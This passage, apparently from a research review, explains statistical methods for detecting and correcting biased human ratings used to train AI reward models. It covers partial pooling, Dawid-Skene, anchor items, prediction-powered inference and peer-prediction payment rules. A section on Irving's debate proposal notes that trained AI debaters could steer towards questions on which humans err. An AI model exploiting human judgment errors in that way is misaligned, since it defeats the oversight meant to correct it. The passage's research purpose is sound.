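With about three ratings per person, PEBS predicted ratings less accurately than a single line fitted to all raters. It did better than the common line with five or more, while separate lines without partial pooling needed 20 to match it. With the correct weights, partial pooling should not do worse on average than the common line. The result at three ratings therefore suggests that PEBS estimated the weights poorly, and they are hard to estimate when each rater's line is fitted to three points. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

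PEBS predicted worse than the common line for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%), even though each had at least six ratings. Some of these would be due to chance, since a method that is better for a rater can still do worse on a handful of test ratings. But partial pooling can also predict poorly for raters who really are unusual, and Raj recommends checking how it affects minority raters when their views matter to the decision.

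A developer can run a short pilot to estimate how much correction is likely to help. Raj gives a formula that uses the variation between raters, the noise and the number of ratings per person. Its forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement on four datasets. On a fifth, MultiPref, it predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. The method assumes that ratings are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for MultiPref's five-point scale. Many rating forms use five or seven points, and for those a many-facet Rasch model with partial pooling of severity may be a better choice.

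### Results on other datasets and models

PEBS also reduced prediction error by 9.66% on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the US rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Every person rated every prompt, for a total of 15,000 ratings, so all the raters are directly linked. Correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse on this dataset, so a simpler correction is not always safe.

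The method failed badly in some tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers scored on five criteria. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Raj treated the five criteria as five raters. The table shows how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence scores for a reward model trained on coherence scores and for one trained on verbosity scores. A negative figure means the error grew.

| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
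|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42% | +43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +20% (not clearly different from zero) | +42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | +43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | +43% |

For Llama-3-8B, PEBS made the error 2.7 times as large. The two models for which PEBS failed had given nearly the same reward to every answer. Raj does not claim that this caused the failures, but it would make slopes hard to estimate, because a line is poorly determined when all its points have almost the same reward. Developers could check for this before applying the correction. The failures are weaker evidence about human raters, because those tests involved no individual raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models Raj tried.

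Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel which answer in each PRISM pair was better, then trained new language models on those labels. The models' accuracy on comparisons by people outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs. These gains are consistent with the unchanged pair accuracy, because relabelling replaces the raters' actual choices. But relabelling also makes the cause of the gains harder to identify, because some of the improvement may come from replacing noisy choices with a reward model's more consistent ones, which could also happen with uncorrected rewards.

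### What a rater's slope can mean

Removing the differences between raters' slopes would lose nothing if they came only from how people use the scale. Raj found that slopes on PRISM varied about 16 times as much as rating noise would produce, and concludes that the variation mostly reflects differences in values. The ratio shows that people's slopes really do differ, but it does not by itself show that values are the cause.

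PEBS can fit a nearly flat line to two different kinds of rater. One agrees with the reward model about which answers are better but scores every answer between 45 and 55. The other uses the whole scale but cares about different things, and so gives high scores to some answers that the reward model ranks low. Stretching the first rater's scores would recover a real preference, but pulling the second rater's slope towards the average would treat a difference of opinion as an error.

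Raters' background information does not separate the two cases either. Raj compared the fitted lines with six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. Only gender was statistically significantly related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. None of the six was significantly related to the slopes.

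## What can be done when all raters lean the same way?

If every rater is too generous or too fond of confident answers, a developer cannot detect the bias from their ratings alone. Correcting it requires outside information, such as a few outputs whose correct scores are known or an assumption about the errors people make, and the correction is only as accurate as that information.

### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a shared bias

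The many-facet Rasch model's predictions don't change if an analyst adds the same constant c to every output's quality and every rater's severity:

(quality + c) − difficulty − (severity + c) − threshold k = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

If every rater in a pool is 1 logit too lenient, the severity estimates look the same as for an unbiased pool, and every output seems 1 logit better than it is. Collecting more ratings can't show whether the raters are lenient or the outputs are better. The software sets the average severity to zero, which amounts to assuming that the raters are right on average. Partial pooling doesn't help, because it pulls each rater's severity estimate towards the pool's average.

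Adding the same constant to every reward matters if a developer wants to know whether outputs are good enough to release, but not for training a model. The constant multiplies exp(r/τ) by the same factor for every answer, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

A shared bias is worse when it depends on an answer's content, because it affects training by raising the rewards of some answers and not others. As with comparisons, the ratings can show which raters give confident answers a larger bonus than other raters do, but not whether the average bonus is zero.

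### The Dawid-Skene model

When raters choose between categories, such as "correct" and "incorrect", analysts often combine their answers with the Dawid-Skene model, from the late 1970s. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model assumes each item has a true label that nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that rater is to give each answer for each true label. For example, a rater might flag 90% of faulty programs but also 20% of sound ones. The model also assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true label is fixed.

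The usual algorithm alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. The first estimates each item's true label from the current confusion matrices:

P(true label is k) is proportional to (share of items with label k) × (product over raters of the probability of their answer if the label is k)

The second step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the confusion matrices and the share of items with each label. The steps repeat until the estimates settle.

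This works well when raters make different mistakes. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the model scored 0.882 with three raters per item, compared with 0.812 for a majority vote. Two of the 12 simulated raters were adversarial, and replacing them with mediocre raters shrank the advantage to about 3 percentage points.

The model fails when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose ten raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is confident. In 80 pairs the confident answer is better, and all ten raters choose it. In the other 20 the confident answer is wrong, but eight raters still choose it. The answers appear in random order, and the data include only whether each rater chose the first or the second.

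| | Accuracy of the eight | Accuracy of the two dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| In truth | 80% | 100% |
| According to the Dawid-Skene model | 100% | 80% |

The model favors the false account over the true one because it assumes that raters make errors independently. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a probability of 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰, or about 2 in 10²², of being wrong on exactly those 20 pairs. The true account requires eight raters to have done so independently and the false account requires only two, so the false account fits better by a factor of about 10¹³⁰. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would increase this factor.

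Recording each choice as "confident" or "candid" instead of "first" or "second" helps, because a confusion matrix can then represent a leaning towards confident answers. The best fit puts the 20 disputed pairs in a separate class and treats the dissenters' choices there as correct. However, the fit would be the same if the dissenters were wrong and just disliked confident answers.

Something similar seems to happen with real ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the model to DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings. It found that the model treated minority disagreement as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe", although this does not show that the minority was right.

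Like the Rasch model, the model also has an exact ambiguity. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that swapping all the true labels, along with the raters' error rates, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. To rule out the swapped version, an analyst has to make an assumption, such as that a chosen rater does better than chance. That assumption is usually safe, but not for questions that most people get wrong.

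### Can behaviour separate what people want from their mistakes?

A more sophisticated statistical model would not remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a much more general version of it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy is what they would do in every possible situation. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

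Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because the planner, the process that turns wants into behaviour, could ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. If a rater always chooses the more flattering answer, the rater may value flattery and choose well, value accuracy but be misled by flattery, or even hate flattery and always choose the opposite of what they want.

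The theorem has two main premises. The first is that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help. In practice, the observer knows less, because they see only a sample of choices. The second is that the planner can be any function, and the result depends on this. Since every reward function remains possible, an AI system that acts for the person can't rule out doing very badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

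Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person wants only to do whatever they do. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a third, about as simple as the original, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

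They also conjecture, with informal support, that any reasonable account of human biases is more complex than the absurd ones. They note, for example, that such an account would have to specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated account could still be the simplest way to reproduce it. Simplicity gives almost no reason to reject the reversed explanation, so that one is harder to dismiss.

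Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which they can't infer from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time.

### How much do weak assumptions help?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how little an observer needs to assume about people's biases. They simulated people moving around a grid in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. An algorithm tried to infer the rewards from their movements, assuming that each person planned in the same way on similar grids. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds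 of simulated people.

| Assumption about the person | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | 67.0% |
| Makes only random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Has unknown biases, but the true rewards are known on some grids | 89.5% |
| Has unknown biases, but is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Has unknown biases, with neither aid | 2.6% |

Either weak assumption was enough to recover most of the reward, and without them the algorithm learned almost nothing useful. But the first gave the algorithm a lot of help, since the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. Learning the planner with a neural network also reduced performance. For people who acted optimally, an exact model of their planning earned 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining learning with what is already known about human biases.

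A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from that choice. An optimist takes the risk to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which one the person prefers.

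We can reasonably assume that raters choose near-optimally on easy questions, but not on questions where most of them prefer a confident wrong answer. Knowing the right answer in some cases is more promising than relying on this assumption.

### Anchor items, expert panels and pairs of models

An anchor item is an output whose correct rating comes from outside the rater pool. The benchmark outputs that link raters to each other don't need correct ratings. If raters score a set of anchor items 0.6 points too high on average, the developer can use that figure to estimate the leniency they share, and so estimate c, which the ratings alone could not determine.

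*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking raters of preference data with questions whose answers are highly certain and whose format resembles that of ordinary items. In an experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, these questions revealed raters' behavior better than traditional attention checks did.

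However, Liu and colleagues selected their anchor items with the help of a reward model, which is reasonable for finding careless raters but poor for finding a shared bias. If the reward model was trained on ratings from people who like confident answers, it may assign a high probability to a confident wrong answer being better, and raters who share that bias will then score well on the anchor items.

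A panel of experts can supply the answer when no test or calculation can. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, combines such a panel with the Dawid-Skene model. Its developers held the labels fixed for a trusted subset, in which each item had five independent annotations. They then used raters' errors on that subset to initialize the raters' confusion matrices.

Anchor items have to measure more than each rater's overall accuracy. Suppose they show that eight raters are right 80% of the time and two are right 99% of the time. On a new question, the eight all make the same mistake and the two choose the right answer. A model that treats the raters' errors as independent multiplies their individual odds of being right, which gives 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, for the eight and 99², or 9,801 to 1, for the two. The model favors the wrong answer by almost 7 to 1 because it counts the shared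 mistake as eight separate pieces of evidence.

Recording the choices as "confident" or "candid" solves this in the earlier example. Anchor items would show that the eight raters choose the confident answer whether or not it is better. Their votes would then get no weight, and the two careful raters would decide the result.

A third standard is a pair of AI models, one known to be better than the other. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from each and assume that:

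P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often the whole population would prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Choices alone cannot separate the two. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) when μ is 1.

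Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. With 30 pairs and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is 0.09, almost as large as the 0.1 gap between μ and chance, so estimating μ for a weak contrast between models takes many more labels.

The method is also designed to find inattentive users, not biased ones. Its standard is what the population prefers, so a preference that everyone shares counts as correct. If the stronger model also sounds more confident, a user who always picks the confident answer will look attentive.

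### Correcting an average with anchor items

Anchor items are expensive, while ordinary ratings are plentiful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small trusted sample with a large untrusted one. They developed the method for predictions from machine-learning models, but it works the same way for ratings:

corrected average = average rating of all outputs − average error on anchor items

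The error on an anchor item is the raters' score minus the correct score. If there are N ordinary outputs and n separate anchor items, the standard error is:

√(variance of errors / n + variance of ratings / N)

Suppose raters give 10,000 outputs an average of 5.8 on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2. They also give 100 anchor items an average of 5.8, but the correct average for those is 5.2. Their errors on the anchor items therefore average 0.6. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected average for the outputs is 5.8 − 0.6 = 5.2, and its standard error is √(0.64/100 + 1.44/10,000) = 0.081. The table assumes that the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1.4.

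| Method | Estimated average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings without correction | 5.80 | 5.78 to 5.82 |
| Anchor items alone | 5.20 | 4.93 to 5.47 |
| Ordinary ratings with correction | 5.20 | 5.04 to 5.36 |

Without the correction, the interval is very narrow and in the wrong place. The corrected interval is as wide as the one 300 anchor items would give by themselves. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the anchor items, so collecting more ordinary ratings would barely improve the estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding in advance how many trusted labels a study needs.

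The method saves labels only if the ordinary ratings correlate well with the correct ones. In this example the correlation is about 0.8. If it were 0.2, the standard error after correction would be 0.166, worse than the 0.14 from using the anchor items alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, which multiplies the ordinary ratings wherever they appear in the calculation. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 removes the ordinary ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the ordinary ratings are biased.

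Correcting the overall average helps when evaluating a model but not when training one, because subtracting 0.6 from every reward doesn't change which outputs score higher than others. For training, the developer can calculate the average error separately for outputs with and without a suspect feature. Suppose 50 confident anchor items have an average error of 1.0 and 50 candid ones have an average error of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each group. This means raters favour confident answers by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.14. Subtracting 0.8 from the scores of confident answers would remove the average bonus without assuming that confidence is unrelated to quality. But if the bonus is larger for wrong answers than for right ones, some bias will remain.

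### What if the anchor items are too easy?

The correction assumes that the anchor items are a random sample of the outputs the developer cares about. In practice, they are often easier than those outputs, because the right answer to an easy question is more certain.

Suppose raters score outputs 0.2 points too high on easy tasks and 1.2 points too high on hard ones. If 80% of the anchor items are easy, the average error on them is 0.4 points. If only half of the real tasks are easy, the average error there is 0.7, so subtracting 0.4 leaves the scores 0.3 points too high on average. Adding more anchor items in the same proportions would make the developer more confident in the 0.4 estimate without correcting it.

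Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to cases like this, if the developer knows how the two mixes differ. Each easy anchor item gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted average error is then 0.7, as it should be. This works only if the correct scores for a given kind of task don't depend on which sample it came from, and if the anchor items include every kind of task, since weighting can't make up for having no hard items.

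The hardest tasks may have no trustworthy answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about an AI system's safety. Developers could train on easier tasks and hope that the result carries over, but they would have to predict whether it does, since they can't check performance on the hard tasks directly.

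Training also makes old anchor items less representative. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters approved far more wrong answers after a model had been trained on human judgments. A correction estimated on the earlier answers would have been too small, so developers need new anchor items from each new version of a model.

### What if the experts share the bias?

Prediction-powered inference moves the raters' average to the average the experts would have given. If the experts are 0.4 points too generous, the true average in the worked case is 4.8, but the corrected interval runs from 5.04 to 5.36. More expert labels would narrow the interval around 5.2.

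An example from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows why the choice of standard matters. They estimated the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms, and their method needed 189 trusted labels to reach a conclusion that took 449 without it. The trusted labels came from volunteers in Galaxy Zoo 2, a citizen-science project. The method corrected the machine's errors as measured against the volunteers' labels, so it could not detect any errors the volunteers shared.

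Experts are often better than ordinary raters at spotting factual errors in their own field. But there is less reason to expect them to resist a confident tone, and on some questions a whole field has been wrong. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing anchor items whose answers don't depend on anyone's impression, such as programs with thorough tests or texts with a known error inserted. For advice and predictions, they can use later outcomes. They can also ask raters to predict each other's answers, which can sometimes reveal that a minority knows something the majority doesn't.

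### Tolerating errors without finding them

In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposes designing oversight that still works when some human judgments are wrong and we don't know which. Two AI systems debate a statement. One, Alice, tries to convince a judge that it is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Human answers to smaller questions settle points in the debate.

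The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of these questions. Bob may choose up to that fraction of the questions and change the human answers however he likes. In theory, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can then win only if some argument for her statement survives any set of errors of that size.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. If Alice claims that at least 90% of 10,000 records are accurate, and people have found 95% of them accurate, Bob can lower the figure only to 94%, so her claim still holds. But if her argument depends on five particular answers, Bob needs to rewrite only one. To be safe, she would need more than 100 separate arguments that share no questions.

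The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could learn to steer towards those questions. Measuring errors on the questions debaters actually ask would avoid this problem. Developers can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

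In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objects that experiments can't verify ε, because many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answers to compare with. He adds that for a hard question, the relevant human answers may be a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could rewrite all of them.

One of Irving's two replies is that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams of experts with more time, and use those answers to estimate ε. This would take a lot of work even if the teams were always right. To be 95% confident that ε is below 1%, a developer would have to check about 300 randomly chosen questions and find no errors. The check would also miss any mistakes that the expert teams share with everyone else.

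Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the debates stop making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, which may be lower than the rate at which people are wrong.

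## Can peer prediction expose or discourage biased ratings?

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It can discourage raters from being careless or hiding what they think, but it can't correct raters who honestly misjudge an output. If most raters make the same mistake, it can pay them more than the few who get it right.

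### Why raters might not report what they think

Most of the biases described so far are sincere, but raters can also misreport on purpose. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that named peer prediction, lists several possible reasons: wanting to be nice, fear of retaliation, a conflict of interest, or worry about how others will see them. It also notes that raters may not bother to form an opinion, because that takes effort and mostly benefits other people.

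Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. If four raters give an answer a 4 out of 7 and a fifth thinks it deserves a 6, an honest 6 makes the average 4.4, while a 7 makes it 4.6. Park and colleagues propose attaching a cost to each report, set so that raters who care about the result do best by reporting honestly.

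Peer prediction usually assumes that raters care only about their pay. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) excludes raters with other motives from its theory, giving the example of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. The assumption probably fits hired raters better than it does members of the public who vote for a chatbot they like.

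### Scoring a rating by what it predicts

The simplest payment rule rewards raters for agreeing, but this can encourage them to hide unusual opinions. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. A buyer paid only for agreeing with the next buyer therefore has an incentive to report a good experience.

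Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a prediction about another rater's report. A report of "bad" becomes a prediction that the other rater will say "good" with a probability of 54%, and a report of "good" becomes a prediction of 71%. The rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the other rater actually said. For the buyer with a bad experience, the expected scores are:

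honest "bad": 0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46 = −0.69

false "good": 0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty now pays better. Raters don't have to calculate anything, but whoever runs the scheme must know all these probabilities in advance.

The result also depends on the other raters being honest. If everyone always says "good", each rater scores log 0.71, or −0.34, every time. A rater who switched to "bad" alone would score log 0.54, or −0.62. Always saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone. This uninformative equilibrium gives raters a higher score than the honest one, which averages −0.63.

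### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way around this problem in 2013 for yes-or-no questions, by using several items. As Shnayder and colleagues explain, a rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same item, and loses a point if their reports on two different items match. On average:

score = P(agree on the same item) − P(agree across different items)

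Suppose two honest raters agree on 80% of outputs, and each calls 60% of outputs good. Their reports on two different outputs match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so each scores 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. A rater who always says "good" matches an honest rater 60% of the time, whether they judge the same output or different ones, and so scores 0. If both raters always say "good", each scores 1 − 1 = 0. The kappa statistic subtracts chance agreement in the same way.

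Shnayder and colleagues extended this to questions with more than two answers. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two answers as a match if they occur on the same item more often than they would by chance, so a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale might match. They prove that no other combination of strategies pays more than answering honestly, and that ignoring the items always pays less.

The proof assumes that raters use the same strategy for every item. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) shows what can happen if raters don't. In the simplest version of the rule, the second item is always the previous one. Two raters who agree to alternate "good" and "bad" would always match on the current item and never match across items, so they would score 1 each time without reading anything. Choosing the second item at random would reduce their score to about 0.5,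 which is still more than 0.28.

Feng and colleagues also point out that two raters who both reverse their answers earn as much as two honest ones. In the example above, they would still agree 80% of the time and score 0.28. As with the Dawid-Skene model, telling which answer means "good" requires outside information, such as whether good outputs are more common than bad ones.

### The Bayesian truth serum

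The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works with a single question and doesn't require anyone to know the probabilities in advance. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, explains that it asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. In its simplest form, the score of a rater who gives answer k is:

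score = log(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j × log(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of raters who gave answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for answer k, and p_j is the share this rater predicted for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is 0 if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

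For example, if 30% of raters call an answer unhelpful but everyone predicted 20%, raters who said "unhelpful" get log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for the first part of the score. Those who said "helpful" get log(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. Everyone gets −0.03 for the second part. The surprisingly popular rule uses a similar comparison to choose an answer rather than set a payment.

The truth serum rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion reasonably take it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the average prediction implies. This reasoning requires a large pool of honest raters who start with the same expectations and draw the same conclusions from the same impression. But Lehmann notes that people's expectations differ widely in publicly available datasets. The truth serum also has equilibria in which raters answer dishonestly and score at least as well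 as they would by being honest.

### Honest raters with a biased perception

All these rules reward raters for reporting what they perceive, so a rater with a biased perception can be honest and still earn full pay. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they describe the problem they address as "not systematic leniency, but the failure to report negative evaluations", however a rater decides what counts as negative.

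Shared bias can raise raters' pay, because it makes their reports more alike. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs are good, and that 20 of the 40 bad ones sound confident. Careful raters judge every output correctly, while misled raters mistake the 20 confident bad outputs for good ones and so call 80 good. Everyone reports honestly, and scores come from the rule that subtracts agreement across different outputs.

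| | Paired with a misled rater | Paired with a careful rater | Average if 90% of the other raters are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled rater | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Careful rater | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A careful rater who knows how the others will react could earn 0.31 instead of 0.26 by rating the output as they do. The proof that honest rating earns the most doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each rater has only one piece of information about an output. This rater knows both that the output is bad and that it sounds confident enough to fool people.

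If only 10% of the other raters were misled, a misled rater would score 0.25 on average and a careful one 0.46. Peer prediction can therefore help expose a bias that few raters share. But a low score shows only that a rater rates differently from the others, so a developer who dismissed the lowest scorers might remove careless raters from one pool and the most careful raters from another.

### When an obvious feature pays better than judgment

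Raters who haven't been misled can still produce biased ratings if they all report something easy to see, such as whether an answer is long. If half the answers are long and raters call every long answer good and every short one bad, two raters will always agree on the same answer, and their ratings of different answers will match half the time. Each rater then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0.28 that honest raters scored, and does less work.

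In general, raters who all judge by a feature present in a share p of outputs earn 2p(1 − p), which is more than 0.28 for any p between about 17% and 83%. Many features of chatbot answers are that common, including lists, hedging and compliments. Payments meant to improve ratings could therefore strengthen a bias tied to content, and the resulting data would look unusually reliable because the raters agreed so often.

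Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. In their model, each rater can get a useful signal about an item's quality by making an effort, and a signal about something superficial with no effort. They show that if a payment rule uses only the raters' reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how the signals relate, honest work won't always be the best-paid equilibrium. This is because the reports alone don't distinguish the signal the rule is meant to reward from an irrelevant one.

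Raters would still have to settle on the same feature. If everyone else reports honestly and length is unrelated to quality, a rater who reports length scores 0. Gao and colleagues concede in a later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), that a large class of students grading each other's essays might not all agree on one superficial feature, but they add that students who combined several could still arrive at similar grades. Raters who skim chatbot responses might do the same without communicating.

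One response is to subtract whatever a superficial feature predicts. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for written reviews. It uses a language model to estimate how much one review of a paper helps to predict another, beyond what the paper's abstract already predicts, so a reviewer who just paraphrases the abstract scores low. On reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's.

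The people who wrote the original reviews were not responding to these payments, so the test shows that the scores can detect shallow reviews, but not that they make people write better ones. To use the method on chatbot ratings, a developer could ask raters to explain their choices and subtract what length or tone predicts. Someone would first have to identify the right features, as with corrections to reward models.

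### Paying more for rare answers

The peer truth serum is meant to reduce raters' temptation to give the expected answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which two raters who both give answer x earn 1/R(x), where R(x) is how common that answer usually is, and raters who give different answers earn nothing.

Suppose that raters call 10% of outputs bad, and that when one rater thinks an output is bad, another agrees 40% of the time. Under simple agreement, a rater who thinks an output is bad should say "good", which has a 60% chance of matching. Under the peer truth serum, the expected payments are:

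honest "bad": 0.40 / 0.10 = 4.0

false "good": 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67

Peer prediction is useful if raters notice problems but are reluctant to mention them. It doesn't help with errors that most raters miss. If raters call 10% of typical outputs bad, but only 5% of them notice a subtle error in this one, a rater who notices it will expect a score of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 for reporting it and 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 for saying the output is good. In general, reporting a problem honestly scores higher only if other raters are more likely to call this output bad than a typical output.

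In 2014, Boi Faltings and colleagues tested the peer truth serum as a remedy for bias. Shnayder and colleagues report that uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem there, but note that the study offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder. Coordination may be easier when raters choose between two chatbot answers, because they have only two options.

Lehmann describes two later experiments with versions of the peer truth serum, one on students grading each other's work in a real class and one on online workers reporting information about themselves. Both found a small but statistically significant improvement in data quality. Participants learned only the basic features of the payment rule, so it is unclear whether they understood it.

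### Adding spot checks

Gao and colleagues recommend checking some of the ratings against those of a trusted person. In peer grading, for example, a teaching assistant could mark a few of the essays. Students would earn more for matching the assistant on those essays and a fixed amount for the rest. A student's reward then doesn't depend on what the others do, so honest work can be the best choice even if the others don't do the same.

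Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction for the unchecked outputs doesn't reduce the number of checks needed for any of the applicable mechanisms they knew of, and can even increase it. For example, a rater might match the trusted rating 80% of the time with effort, or 60% of the time by always saying "good". A match on a checked output earns 1 point, and the rater would give up 0.05 points per output to avoid the effort. With fixed pay for unchecked outputs, effort becomes worthwhile once the developer checks 25% of outputs, because 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.05. Raising the reward for a match to 10 points would reduce the required share to 2.5%.

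Suppose the developer uses peer prediction for unchecked outputs and gives raters 1 point for matching the trusted rating on a checked output. Raters who all report an obvious feature earn 0.5 points on each unchecked output, while honest raters earn 0.28. If the feature is unrelated to quality, reports based on it match the trusted rating half the time. Honest rating then earns more only when the developer checks more than about 52% of outputs, because the checks also have to outweigh the reward for coordinating.

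A spot check is like an anchor item, but it is meant to change raters' behaviour rather than measure their error. It can lower misled raters' pay even if they all make the same mistake, as long as the trusted person doesn't make it too. But a financial incentive works only if raters can do better by trying harder, and the possible bonus in Recchia and colleagues' study made no significant difference.

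### Do the payments change what people report?

Experiments have produced mixed results. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first test of Miller and colleagues' method, using Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants played many rounds of a simple game in which they received a signal and were asked to report it. According to Lehmann, participants soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, and people who received a fixed payment were more honest. The game made coordination easy by showing participants what each combination of reports would earn. It also favored fixed pay because honesty took no effort.

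Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum don't show whether its payments work. Researchers usually told people that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because any effect could come from the statement alone. The statement may also be false, since honesty pays best only if the theory's assumptions hold.

Telling people that honest answers earn more money seems to change their answers. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate, and Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on donating to a public good. Both studies compared hypothetical answers with real decisions.

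| | Real decision | Hypothetical answer | Hypothetical answer after hearing that honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec, share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee, share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

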